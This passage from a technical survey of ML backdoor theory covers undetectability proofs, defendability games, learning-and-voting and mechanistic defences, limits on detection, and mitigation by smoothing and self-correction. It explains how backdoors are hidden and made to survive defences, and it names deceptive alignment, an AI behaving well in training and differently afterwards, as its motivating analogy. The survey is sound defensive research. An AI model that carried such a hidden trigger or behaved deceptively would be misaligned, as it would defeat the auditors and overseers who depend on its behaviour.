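which is higher than the ordinary PCA threshold of √(d/t). The gap widens as d grows. If θ is √(d/t) × (log d)^(1/4), for example, it meets their condition, but ordinary PCA detects the spike efficiently. The assumption as they state it is therefore false at α = 1/2. When α is smaller, √d eventually overtakes k√(log d), so the problem disappears in large enough networks.

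This is also the case tested in the paper's CIFAR-10 ResNet experiment, since its k of 22 is √512 rounded down. With ten altered units, ordinary PCA should begin to work when θ is about 7, well below the paper's limit of about 17. At θ = 17, even the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.5.

The theorem is easy to repair by also requiring θ to be small compared with √(d/t), but the experiments don't meet that condition. To reach the PCA threshold, the attacker would have to make the signal about 36 times weaker relative to the noise, and nobody has shown that the trigger would still work.

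### What a claim about a deployed model would need

A concrete claim is already possible for the signature backdoor, because the forger in the proof takes little longer than the auditor and there are published estimates of how many steps it takes to forge standard signatures. If forging takes about 2^128 steps, an auditor limited to 2^80 steps has an advantage of roughly 2^(−48). This estimate applies only to auditors who cannot read the network.

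For a backdoor hidden in the weights, a similar claim would need estimates of four things:

- **The size of the hidden problem.** The estimate needs the number of coordinates in the key, the number of units, the strength of the noise or spike, and the precision of the stored weights.
- **The cost of the best known attack at that size.** For the cosine backdoor, this includes lattice reduction and methods that first guess which inputs the key covers. For sparse PCA, it includes ordinary PCA, better methods for sparse spikes, and searches that guess part of the key. Cryptographers usually measure such attacks on smaller problems and extrapolate.
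- **The auditor's advantage per model, and the number of models.** An advantage of 0.08 means little for one network but a great deal for several hundred.
- **The trigger's reliability at the same settings.** A proof for a weak signal and an experiment with a strong one do not add up to a working undetectable backdoor.

These estimates would need revision whenever attacks improved. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. Nobody has published such a record for CLWE or sparse PCA at the sizes of real network layers.

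## When triggers can be recognised as the model is used

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan classifier has a backdoor could still check each application as it arrives. The bank would then have the input as well as the weights, and would only have to decide whether that one application is a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when a defender can do this. They call a class of functions defendable if some method recognises triggers reliably, whichever functions in the class the attacker uses.

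### The game

The functions take n bits as input and answer 0 or 1. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance, and the game runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
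4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the defender receives f and a fresh random input from D. On tails the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input, and wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can draw further inputs from D, but never sees the other function. If ε is one in a million, the backdoored classifier decides at most one ordinary application in a million differently. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing would win half the time.

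### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and nothing in the functions would show which it was. Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the attacker has already committed to the original function, f.

Christiano and colleagues show why the attacker must choose f before seeing x*, using a class in which each function outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. All inputs are equally likely. If the attacker saw x* first, they could make it the special input of f and give f* a different special input at random. The "backdoor" would then remove a special case. Whether the coin landed heads or tails, the defender would see a function whose special input was unrelated to the input they were given, so no method could beat guessing.

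In the actual game, the attacker fixes f first, and x* is almost certainly not f's special input. So f(x*) = 0, and the only function in the class that outputs 1 on x* is the one whose special input is x*. The defender wins almost every time by rejecting any input that produces a 1.

The random trigger fits a supplier like Snoogle in one respect, since Snoogle wants to help whichever customer pays. But a signed application is not a random draw from the bank's ordinary applications, as the game's trigger would be. The attacker in the game also builds f* around a single known trigger, while one signature backdoor works for any number of customers.

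### VC dimension and PAC learning

Whether a class is defendable depends mainly on how flexible it is. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income reaches some cut-off. A suitable cut-off can approve or refuse any single applicant, but no cut-off can approve the lower earner of two applicants and refuse the higher earner, so the VC dimension is 1. If the bank instead approves incomes between a lower and an upper limit, it can label two applicants with different incomes in all four ways. With three applicants, it cannot approve the lowest and highest earners and refuse the one in between, so the dimension is 2.

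A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an algorithm that sees enough random labelled examples will very probably find a rule that is right on nearly all new ones. For the income rule, the algorithm can use the lowest income among the approved examples as its cut-off. After 99 examples, it misjudges a new applicant only if that person is the lowest approved earner of all 100, which happens at most 1% of the time. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth generalised this in 1994 by proving that, for any class of VC dimension d, some method predicts the next label from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m.

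### Learning the function again and taking a vote

A defender with unlimited computation can use this theorem to estimate what the original function would have answered on a suspicious input. Even if the function being checked has a backdoor, it agrees with the original almost everywhere, so the defender can draw ordinary inputs, label them with that function, learn from these examples, and predict the label of the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the function's own answer, that is evidence of a trigger.

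There must be enough examples to make the prediction accurate, but few enough that they are unlikely to include an input on which the backdoored function has changed. For example, if d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, the proof uses about 1/(5ε) = 20,000 examples, so the chance of including such an input is at most 1/5. If they include none, the prediction is wrong at most 10/20,000 = 0.05% of the time.

An error rate of 1/5 would be too high for a single prediction, so the defender repeats the process with fresh examples, say 2,000 times, and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions disagree with the function. On average, changed inputs spoil at most about 400 of these runs, and the chance that they spoil 500 or more is below 1 in 20,000. The defender wins at least 99.85% of the time, and in general with probability at least 1 − 15dε.

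Christiano and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker labels the d − 1 inputs at random and then flips the trigger's label. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the flip gives the defender no information. The defender therefore wins with probability at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, which is 1/2 for d = 1,001 and ε = 1/1,000. A defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is far below 1/d.

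That is a demanding condition for large networks. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's explanation of the work Christiano and colleagues did there, puts a network's VC dimension close to its number of parameters. For a billion parameters, the bound guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 1.5 trillion. The defender would then have to learn about a thousand times, from some 300 billion examples each time. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and the Alignment Research Center notes that this would also help a defence based on learning.

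A second method avoids learning from scratch. The defender picks one function at random from those that resemble the one it was given, with closer ones more likely, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If the neighbourhood is wide enough, f and f* have nearly the same neighbours, so the function picked will probably disagree with f* on a trigger. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the method by adding Gaussian noise to a network's weights, which would take much less computation than training a thousand new networks.

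### Defending without learning

The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient PAC learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, and the rest of the voting argument still holds. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as the attacker is allowed to change only a small enough fraction of the answers.

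A class of functions can be defendable even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2^n functions, each of which gives a random answer to each of the 2^n inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because its answers on known inputs don't help predict its answers on the others. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the class contains no f* that resembles f for the attacker to use, and the defender can accept everything.

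The defender's win there means little, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class to let each function have one exception, written openly into its description. The attacker can now always build a backdoor, but the defender can always detect it by checking whether the input is the listed exception. Both examples assume that everyone can look up answers in an enormous random table. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which are practical to compute, could replace the table, but they have not proved it.

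Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, such as whether the applicant owns a home, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Researchers do not know an efficient way to learn trees of polynomial size from random examples, even when all inputs are equally likely. A defender can still recognise triggers by counting how many different bits the tree checks before it reaches a leaf.

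Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 17 with probability 2^(−17), about 1 in 131,000. Even 1,000 such leaves together would receive less than 1% of random inputs, so false alarms are rare.

Every trigger must reach a deep leaf. The two trees give different answers on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original tree and the backdoored one. Because the trees differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, this group can be no larger than that. But an input belongs to the group if it matches the trigger on the bits that the two trees test, so the group's share of all inputs is at least 2 to the power of minus the sum of the two depths. With ε = 10^(−10), the depths must add up to at least 34. A random trigger has a better than 99% chance of reaching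 depth 16 or less in the original tree, in which case it must reach depth 18 or more in the backdoored one.

This defence evaluates the tree once and learns nothing. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic, because it examines how the function arrived at its answer. They also give an example that shows why the idea is hard to extend to logical formulas. The formula "C and D" has a backdoored version,

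((((A or (D and B)) and B) or (D and C)) and C),

which differs only when A, B and C are true and D is false. Similar formulas exist for any number of variables, and again differ on a single input. Yet every gate in them receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looks for a gate in an unusual state finds nothing. Rewriting the formula as "(A and B and C) or (C and D)" exposes the rare condition, but the defender has to know to rewrite it.

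### Circuits and punctured keys

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. The proof needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build one from a generator that turns one random-looking string into two. Starting from the key, the generator produces a left and a right string, then two more from each of those, and so on. Each bit of the input determines whether to go left or right at one level, and the string at the end of the path is the output.

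The owner of the key can also puncture it, so that it works on every input except one. To puncture it at the input 010, the owner gives out only the strings for the branches 1, 00 and 011, which lead off the path to 010. Anyone with these strings can compute the outputs for the other seven inputs, but the output for 010 still looks random to them.

In the game, the attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that uses the full key to compute one pseudorandom bit for each input. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that uses a key punctured at x* and stores the flipped bit for x* separately, so the two programs' outputs differ only at x*.

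To show that the defender cannot tell the original program from the backdoored one, Christiano and colleagues consider a third program, with the punctured key and the correct stored bit. It gives the same answers as the original on every input, so iO hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, and someone with the punctured key cannot tell whether that bit is correct. A defender who won noticeably more than half the time would break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function.

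The defender fails here only because its computation is limited. The attacker changes one answer in 2^n, and the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n, so a defender with unlimited computation would succeed almost every time by voting.

The attacker also had to start from a function that is impossible to learn, and no bank would buy a classifier whose answers look random. The voting proof assumes that the original function belongs to a learnable class, but does not assume this of the backdoored one. So if the honest loan rule is easy to learn and the trigger is a random ordinary application, obfuscating the backdoored version does not protect the attacker from voting.

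### Why this does not contradict the impossibility proofs

The earlier proofs are about judging a model before it receives any particular input. The Alignment Research Center calls this static detection, and calls detection at the moment of use dynamic. Dynamic detection can be easy even when static detection is impossible, as the class of functions with one special input shows. Suppose an honest supplier picks the special input at random. The attacker's special input is the trigger, which is also random, so clean and backdoored functions have exactly the same distribution. An auditor who sees only the function therefore cannot do better than guessing, even with unlimited computation. A defender who also sees the trigger can reject it immediately, because the function outputs 1 on it.

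Dynamic detection is never harder than static detection of the same pair of functions, because the defender can ignore the input. Both fail against the obfuscated circuits. Static undetectability doesn't settle whether a defender can recognise a trigger for the cosine and signature backdoors. The defendability theorems don't settle it either, because those triggers don't come from the ordinary distribution of inputs.

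Checking inputs as they arrive can produce many false alarms. In the game, a trigger appears half the time, but at a real bank triggers might make up one in a million applications, or none. The defender in the voting example rejects up to 0.1% of clean inputs. If one application in a million is a trigger, false alarms could outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one, and the bank would need some further way to examine the applications it flagged.

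### No detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether one detector could work without any assumptions about the data or the attack. In its setting, an attacker may replace a fraction of the training examples with examples from another distribution, and the supplier then trains the model normally. The detector is given the model and some clean data and must decide whether the attacker altered the training data.

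They prove the impossibility for a much better-informed detector, which sees all the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. If it still fails, so does one that sees only the model. The proof resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose K different examples are possible and equally likely. The attacker secretly draws a list of βK of them, where β is a small fraction, and takes the replacements from this list. Until some entry on the list comes up twice, the training data look exactly like clean data. To keep the error rate at α or below, the detector therefore needs about

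N ≈ √(βK × ln(1/(2α)))

training examples. With a trillion possible examples, β = 0.001 and α = 10%, N is about 40,000. A CIFAR-10 picture has 256^3072 possible values, and the same calculation gives more than 10^3697 examples. Among the data sets that Pichler and colleagues considered, only small tables come within reach, such as the Iris flower measurements, for which the formula gives about 60. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee anything better than a coin toss.

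The theorem counts any sufficiently different source of training data as an attack, and the hard case in its proof is barely a backdoor in the usual sense. The replacements are ordinary examples with their ordinary labels, so training on them would give the attacker no particular control over the model. Pichler and colleagues also give a small example in which the attack does harm. The detector projects two-dimensional data onto one line and tests whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line flips the labels of half the examples and moves the points so that the projection stays the same. This shifts the trained classifier's boundary without the test detecting the change.

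If the attacker's distribution is also known, a detector can use the standard test for choosing between two known distributions, and may do very well. In practice, every detector therefore depends on some assumption about the attack or the data, which its designers should state. Pichler and colleagues extend the result to flagging single inputs. The result is compatible with the defendability theorems because those theorems assume that the functions come from a limited class and the trigger from the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

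### Backdoors learned from labels

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom than one who writes the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of triggers and non-triggers can run the same training and learn it too. So the attacker cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn.

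Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. Under the other rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret coefficient, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists under this rule, even though the attacker's models had learned to separate most of their training examples. Because the lists had only 16 numbers, this result shows the limits of ordinary training rather than cryptographic hardness.

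The result depends on the defender having representative examples of triggers, which a bank that has never seen a trigger would lack. In another experiment, Kaneko used a trigger-reconstruction method to find candidate triggers and labelled them by watching how the backdoored model responded. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. The approach worked for up to eight strings, though it usually needed more examples than it did with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

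The theorem also does not cover cryptographic backdoors. Attackers install these through the random numbers used in training, or by writing the weights directly, so they can use a rule that nobody could learn from examples.

### Where trained networks fall

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable from random examples? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Income cut-offs | Yes | Yes, by learning and voting |
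| Decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Not known | Yes, by checking the depth of the leaf |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if a problem related to the RSA cipher is hard | Not known |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if iO and one-way functions exist |

Neural networks can compute any circuit of polynomial size, so the last row applies to the class of all networks. An ordinary trained network is much more limited, because gradient descent found it from data. If a second network can learn to imitate the first from its answers, a defender can try learning and voting. No theorem guarantees that this will work, because nobody has a mathematical description of the functions that training produces.

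Christiano and colleagues studied the problem because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training and differently when it detects that training is over. The cue that changes its behaviour would correspond to the trigger. They acknowledge that the analogy is weakest on the randomness of the trigger, which makes defence possible, because nothing would make such a cue random. Learning the function again might also reproduce the problem, since learning caused it. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which would look for the part of the network that recognises the cue.

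Knowing how the model was made could also help. In the obfuscated example, a defender with the unpunctured key could compute the right answer for x* and recognise the trigger immediately. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), draws the same lesson for trained networks. ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to the network, because iO could make the finished weights impossible to analyse in the worst case.

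Progress on recognising triggers by their mechanism has been slow. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that the Alignment Research Center has largely set it aside. Others are still working on it experimentally, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses backdoors as its test case. The Center is concentrating on a more basic task, predicting a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its answers. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights, but the work has yet to be extended to trained networks. Christiano, who has returned to lead the group, writes in *Returning to ARC* that explanations of trained networks very probably exist. He thinks it less likely than not that finding them is practical, and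 gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

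## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor can still change how it uses the classifier. Even a backdoored classifier has to answer ordinary applications correctly, or the bank would reject it. Mitigation methods use this to infer the answer to a suspicious application from the classifier's answers to other inputs. The methods that have proofs only query the classifier, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights.

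### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a first theorem of this kind in 2022, alongside their backdoors. Instead of running the model h on an input x, the bank makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, and averages the model's scores, which lie between −1 and 1. Call this average h̃(x). Two inputs that are close together have nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much, however abruptly h itself jumps:

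|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.84/σ) × ‖x − y‖.

This bound requires no assumption about the model or the data. The number of copies does not depend on the size of the input, and about 1,060 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability.

Averaging also distorts correct answers. To bound the added error, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true function is L-Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. The average error then rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of entries in the input. More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy further. If the bank doubts the assumptions, it can still smooth the model and measure its accuracy on the bank's own labelled applications.

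The theorem's two bounds guarantee little protection. Suppose every entry lies between −1 and 1, and the true score reaches −1 for some inputs and 1 for others. No two inputs are more than 2√d apart, so L is at least 1/√d and the bound on the added error is at least 2σ. At σ = 0.5 this is at least 1, which the bank could match by always answering 0. Even with that much noise, the first bound rules out a swing from −1 to 1 only for triggers shorter than about 0.26, and changing a single entry from 1 to −1 takes a trigger of length 2. Both bounds describe the worst case, and smoothing may do better in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues point to experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in which several smoothed networks remained accurate.

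### Triggers that survive the noise

An attacker who knows the noise level σ can use a trigger much larger than the noise. The bank can respond only by adding more noise, which eventually makes the model useless.

Adding noise to the input is an unreliable defence against the signature backdoor. One wrong bit invalidates a signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that the attacker can protect the signature with an error-correcting code. In the simplest such code, the attacker writes each of the 512 bits into the input 101 times, and the verifier takes the majority. If noise flips a random 20% of the entries, the chance that any of the 512 majorities is wrong is below one in ten million. The signature now takes up 51,712 entries instead of 512. Whatever the attacker signs must also survive the noise. If it is a separate message, encoded in the same way, a customer could copy the message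 and its signature into another application, and the backdoor would no longer be non-replicable.

Smoothing also fails against an attacker who wants to control the answer for a particular person. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority whose model supplier keeps a secret list of people whose returns should always pass. The supplier can make the model give the wrong answer for every input near a favoured person's return. Nearly all the noisy copies of that return then get the wrong answer, so averaging the answers doesn't correct the error. These inputs are such a small share of all possible returns that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

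### Asking about unrelated inputs

The defence in *Oblivious Defense* queries the model far from the suspicious input, at points the attacker could not have predicted. It builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting programs that are wrong on some inputs. The method applies to functions that are random self-reducible, which means that anyone can calculate the function's value at any chosen input from its values at random inputs.

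Linear functions are the simplest case. Suppose the true function is

f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ (mod 17),

and the bank wants its value at x = (4, 9), which is 6. The attacker has made the model return 0 there. The bank picks a random pair r, say (10, 2), and asks the model for f(r), which is 6, and for f(x + r) = f(14, 11), which is 12. Because f is linear, f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), so the bank subtracts and gets 12 − 6 = 6. It has found the right answer without ever running the model on x.

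Taken separately, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 289 possible pairs, whatever x is. If the model is wrong on 1% of all pairs, each query has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the difference is right at least 98% of the time. The bank can repeat this with 25 fresh values of r and take the most common result, which is wrong with probability below 10^(−15).

The attacker can choose x freely here, whereas the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game was random. But the attacker has to deliver the model before the bank draws r, so they cannot know which answers to corrupt.

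### Extrapolating along a line

In arithmetic modulo 17, x + r is always a valid input because sums wrap around, but adding real quantities can give a result outside the range of the data. If incomes in the data run up to 200,000, adding a random income of 120,000 to one of 150,000 gives 270,000, where nobody has tested the model and the attacker can have it return anything. Even sums within that range are not distributed like ordinary inputs.

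Goldwasser and colleagues therefore pick two random points on a straight line through x so that each point, on its own, is evenly distributed over the set of inputs. A linear function's values at two points determine it along the whole line, so the bank can extrapolate from them to x. The method assumes that the set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over it.

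Suppose the set is a ball in n dimensions and x is at its centre. To sample correctly, the bank chooses a distance t from the centre with probability density proportional to t^(n−1), which puts most points near the surface. If it instead picked points evenly along a radius, half of them would fall within half the radius of the centre. In ten dimensions, that inner ball holds only 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, of the volume, so an attacker could spoil half of the queries by corrupting about 0.1% of the inputs.

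As a result, the two points are usually close to each other and far from x, and extrapolation magnifies small errors. In 100 dimensions, they might be 0.98 and 0.99 from the centre. If the model's scores there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the estimate at the centre is off by about 0.2. To guarantee an answer within δ of the truth, the theorem requires the model's error to be at most δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this limit is 0.00005.

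In return, the number of queries does not depend on n, and the bank needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. But the attacker still controls the answer within the margin of δ. A second method uses labelled examples to estimate and subtract any systematic bias in the model's scores. If the errors in the true labels are random instead of malicious, the attacker can no longer push the average answer up or down, and errors grow by a factor of roughly n^0.9 instead of n.

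The method extends to polynomials of degree k with k + 1 points on each line, but errors can then grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs, this factor is 160,000, up to constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth on the order of n raised to a multiple of k is unavoidable. For example, the functions 0 and 1 − ‖x‖² differ by 1 at the centre of a high-dimensional ball but are almost equal on nearly all of it, because nearly all of its volume lies close to the surface. A model that always returns 0 is therefore accurate for both, and the bank cannot learn from its answers which value is right at the centre.

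### Rebuilding the whole model

These methods are local mitigators, which take one input and return one corrected answer. A global mitigator produces an entire clean model, so the bank can discard the suspicious one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a global mitigator for inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1, where every combination is equally likely.

Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the signs. For instance, if +1 stands for "true" and −1 for "false", the rule "x₁ and x₂" equals

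−1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size, so this rule is 1/2-heavy.

An attacker who changes few answers can change these weights only slightly, because the squared changes in all the weights add up to the average squared change in the output. If the model is accurate enough, the weights that should be zero stay below τ/3, and the others stay above 2τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, finds every parity with a large weight by querying the model. The bank keeps only this list of parities and re-estimates their weights from labelled examples it trusts. The list is almost certain to be the same for every sufficiently accurate model, so the new model's distribution is nearly the same, in total variation distance, whichever of these models the attacker supplied.

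Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs are heavy functions, and for some of them mitigation takes much less computation than learning. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, while a standard method for learning functions built from parities of at most log₂ n inputs each takes about n^(log n) steps. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn even the functions among these that depend on only log₂ n inputs in total.

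However, the model must be very accurate. Its error rate can be at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for the two-input rule above. For decision trees of depth 10 with 1,024 inputs, τ can be as small as 1/512, which limits the error rate to about one in 38 million. The bank would need more than 100 million labelled examples to confirm an error rate that low.

The true function must have some structure. If its values at different inputs were unrelated, answers at other inputs would not help with x. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in this case, a mitigator could save at most a constant factor compared with learning from a number of labelled examples equal to its examples and queries combined. They also use a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which implies that querying a model has no general advantage over learning from random examples if nothing is known about the input distribution. The bank can test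 whether the model is accurate, but in general it has to assume that the true function has the required form.

### Correcting answers that nobody can flag

When each question has only one right answer, anyone who can correct a model's answers can also detect the wrong ones by comparing each corrected answer with the model's own, as in the voting defence. With self-correction, this check would flag the model's ordinary mistakes as well as triggers.

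*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies defences against attackers who choose inputs to fool an honestly trained model. In an earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for classification, defence by detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. This equivalence does not extend to generative tasks, such as writing a reply, because two different outputs may both be acceptable and the defender may be unable to check either. For one such task, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

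The task involves a long computation that nobody can speed up with more processors. Each question is a certified record of the computation up to some step ℓ, and a correct answer is a record that extends to at least step ℓ + √ℓ. Half of the questions are encrypted so nobody without the key can see how long the record is.

Suppose training the model took a trillion steps. The attacker gives the model a question and keeps feeding its answers back as new questions. Each correct answer adds to a record of work, which within a few million rounds would exceed the work done in training. A model that spends little computation on each answer must therefore fail at some point. The questions are encrypted and the attacker holds the key, so the attacker can see where the model fails. The defender cannot distinguish the question on which the model fails from any other encrypted question.

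A defender who computes after receiving the question does not need to recognise it as an attack. With homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, the defender can extend any record by roughly another million steps and return a valid answer. This takes about the square root of the work of training.

The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools: a form of homomorphic encryption, problems that resist parallel computing, short zero-knowledge proofs that a computation is correct, and a way to update such proofs as the computation continues. The task is artificial, and the result does not carry over directly to backdoors. Gluch and colleagues point out that their defender trained the model and wants it to be clean, whereas the bank received its model from a supplier it does not trust. Their defender also computes the corrected answers without using the published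 model, so the proof does not show how to repair a suspicious one.

### Treatments without a guarantee

Fine-tuning, pruning and adding noise to the weights are other ways to try to remove a backdoor without finding it. In the 2026 experiments on trained image classifiers, each worked on some networks but not others. The table gives the trigger's success rate before and after treatment, with its success rate on a clean network in brackets where available.

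| Treatment | A case where the backdoor survived | A case where it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the final layers (Choudhary and colleagues) | ViT, CIFAR-10: 99.6% to above 99% | ResNet, house numbers: 80% to 3% |
| Pruning (Eggen and colleagues) | ResNet, tissue samples: 88% to 99% (27%) | ViT, blood cells: 98% to 44% (25%) |
| Noise added to the weights (Eggen and colleagues) | ViT, blood cells: 89% to 93% (0%) | ResNet, blood cells: 90% to 55% (49%) |

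In the tissue network, pruning made the trigger more reliable. A bank could not tell which of these outcomes it had got, because it would need the trigger to measure them. Eggen and colleagues note that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it goes on long enough, since it eventually amounts to training the network again. However, a client able to retrain the network would have had less reason to hire a supplier. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should put more effort into mitigation that does not depend on detection.

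### Images and language

The mitigation theorems in *Oblivious Defense* need structure that image and language tasks appear to lack. Adding a random photograph to a picture of a boot produces a jumble, and no known rule connects the jumble's label to the labels of the two pictures. We also can't infer a model's accuracy on jumbles from its accuracy on real photographs. Sampling points on a line through the boot picture doesn't help either, because real photographs are not spread evenly over a convex set. For text, it is unclear what adding two prompts would mean.

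Both kinds of task have weaker regularities. A mirrored image of a boot still shows a boot, and a reworded question usually has the same answer. A defender can use these regularities to generate new queries, but the new inputs still resemble the original. An attacker can design a trigger that survives mirroring or rewording, just as a trigger can survive noise. Self-correction is secure because each query, taken alone, contains no information about x.

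A loan score may come closer to what the theorems require, since it could be nearly linear in a few quantities such as income and debt. But incomes are not spread evenly over a range, and if the rule were linear, the bank could learn it from a modest number of past loans without any supplier. Similarly, the method above can correct a language model's answers to modular addition problems, but using a calculator is simpler. Mitigation is most useful when the true function has enough structure for self-correction but is still hard to learn, as with the decision trees of logarithmic depth. Nobody has shown that recognising images or answering questions in ordinary language is such a task.

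Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether broader families of functions, common in real data, can be self-corrected. They also suggest looking inside the model. Their mitigators use only the model's answers, but a defender who knows its architecture or reads its weights might find other ways to derive one answer from many.

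## What an auditor must be able to trust for detection to be provable

Every white-box undetectable backdoor relies on a choice that an honest trainer is also free to make. Snoogle can plant a key in a layer of random weights because an honest trainer's random weights could take almost any values, and it can hide a check in an obfuscated network because an honest supplier might obfuscate too. Without that freedom, detection becomes simple. If the public data, code and random seed determine the trained network down to the last bit, the clean reference contains only one network, and an auditor can win the guessing game every time by repeating the training and comparing the two files.

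A bank that could repeat the whole training would hardly need Snoogle, so a bank that uses Snoogle needs ways to get some of this certainty with less work.

### Taking the random numbers away from the supplier

The cosine backdoor and Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor are both hidden in the random weights of a first layer that training never changes. The bank can rule out both without repeating any training by giving Snoogle a seed, a short random number that a standard generator expands into all the first-layer weights. When the network arrives, the bank expands the same seed and checks that the weights match. For 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, generating the million numbers takes a fraction of a second.

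Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this remedy and two others. The supplier could prove that it sampled the random numbers correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate the numbers together. Disclosing the numbers afterwards isn't enough, because these white-box backdoors stay undetectable even to a client who sees the numbers.

Disclosing a seed should work better, though this is an inference, not a published theorem. If the generator is cryptographically secure, Snoogle cannot work back from planted weights to a seed that produces them. It can only try one seed after another. In the main test network of Collins and colleagues, about one honest draw in five fitted the key, so the probability that all 1,200 units would fit a given key is about 10^(−839). Trying a billion billion seeds would hardly improve those odds.

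A supplier who picks the seed can still influence the result. If one honestly trained network in a thousand would approve a certain applicant, Snoogle can train with a few thousand seeds and deliver a network that does. Someone else should therefore choose the seed. But if the bank chooses it alone, a regulator has to trust the bank not to search for a favorable seed in the same way.

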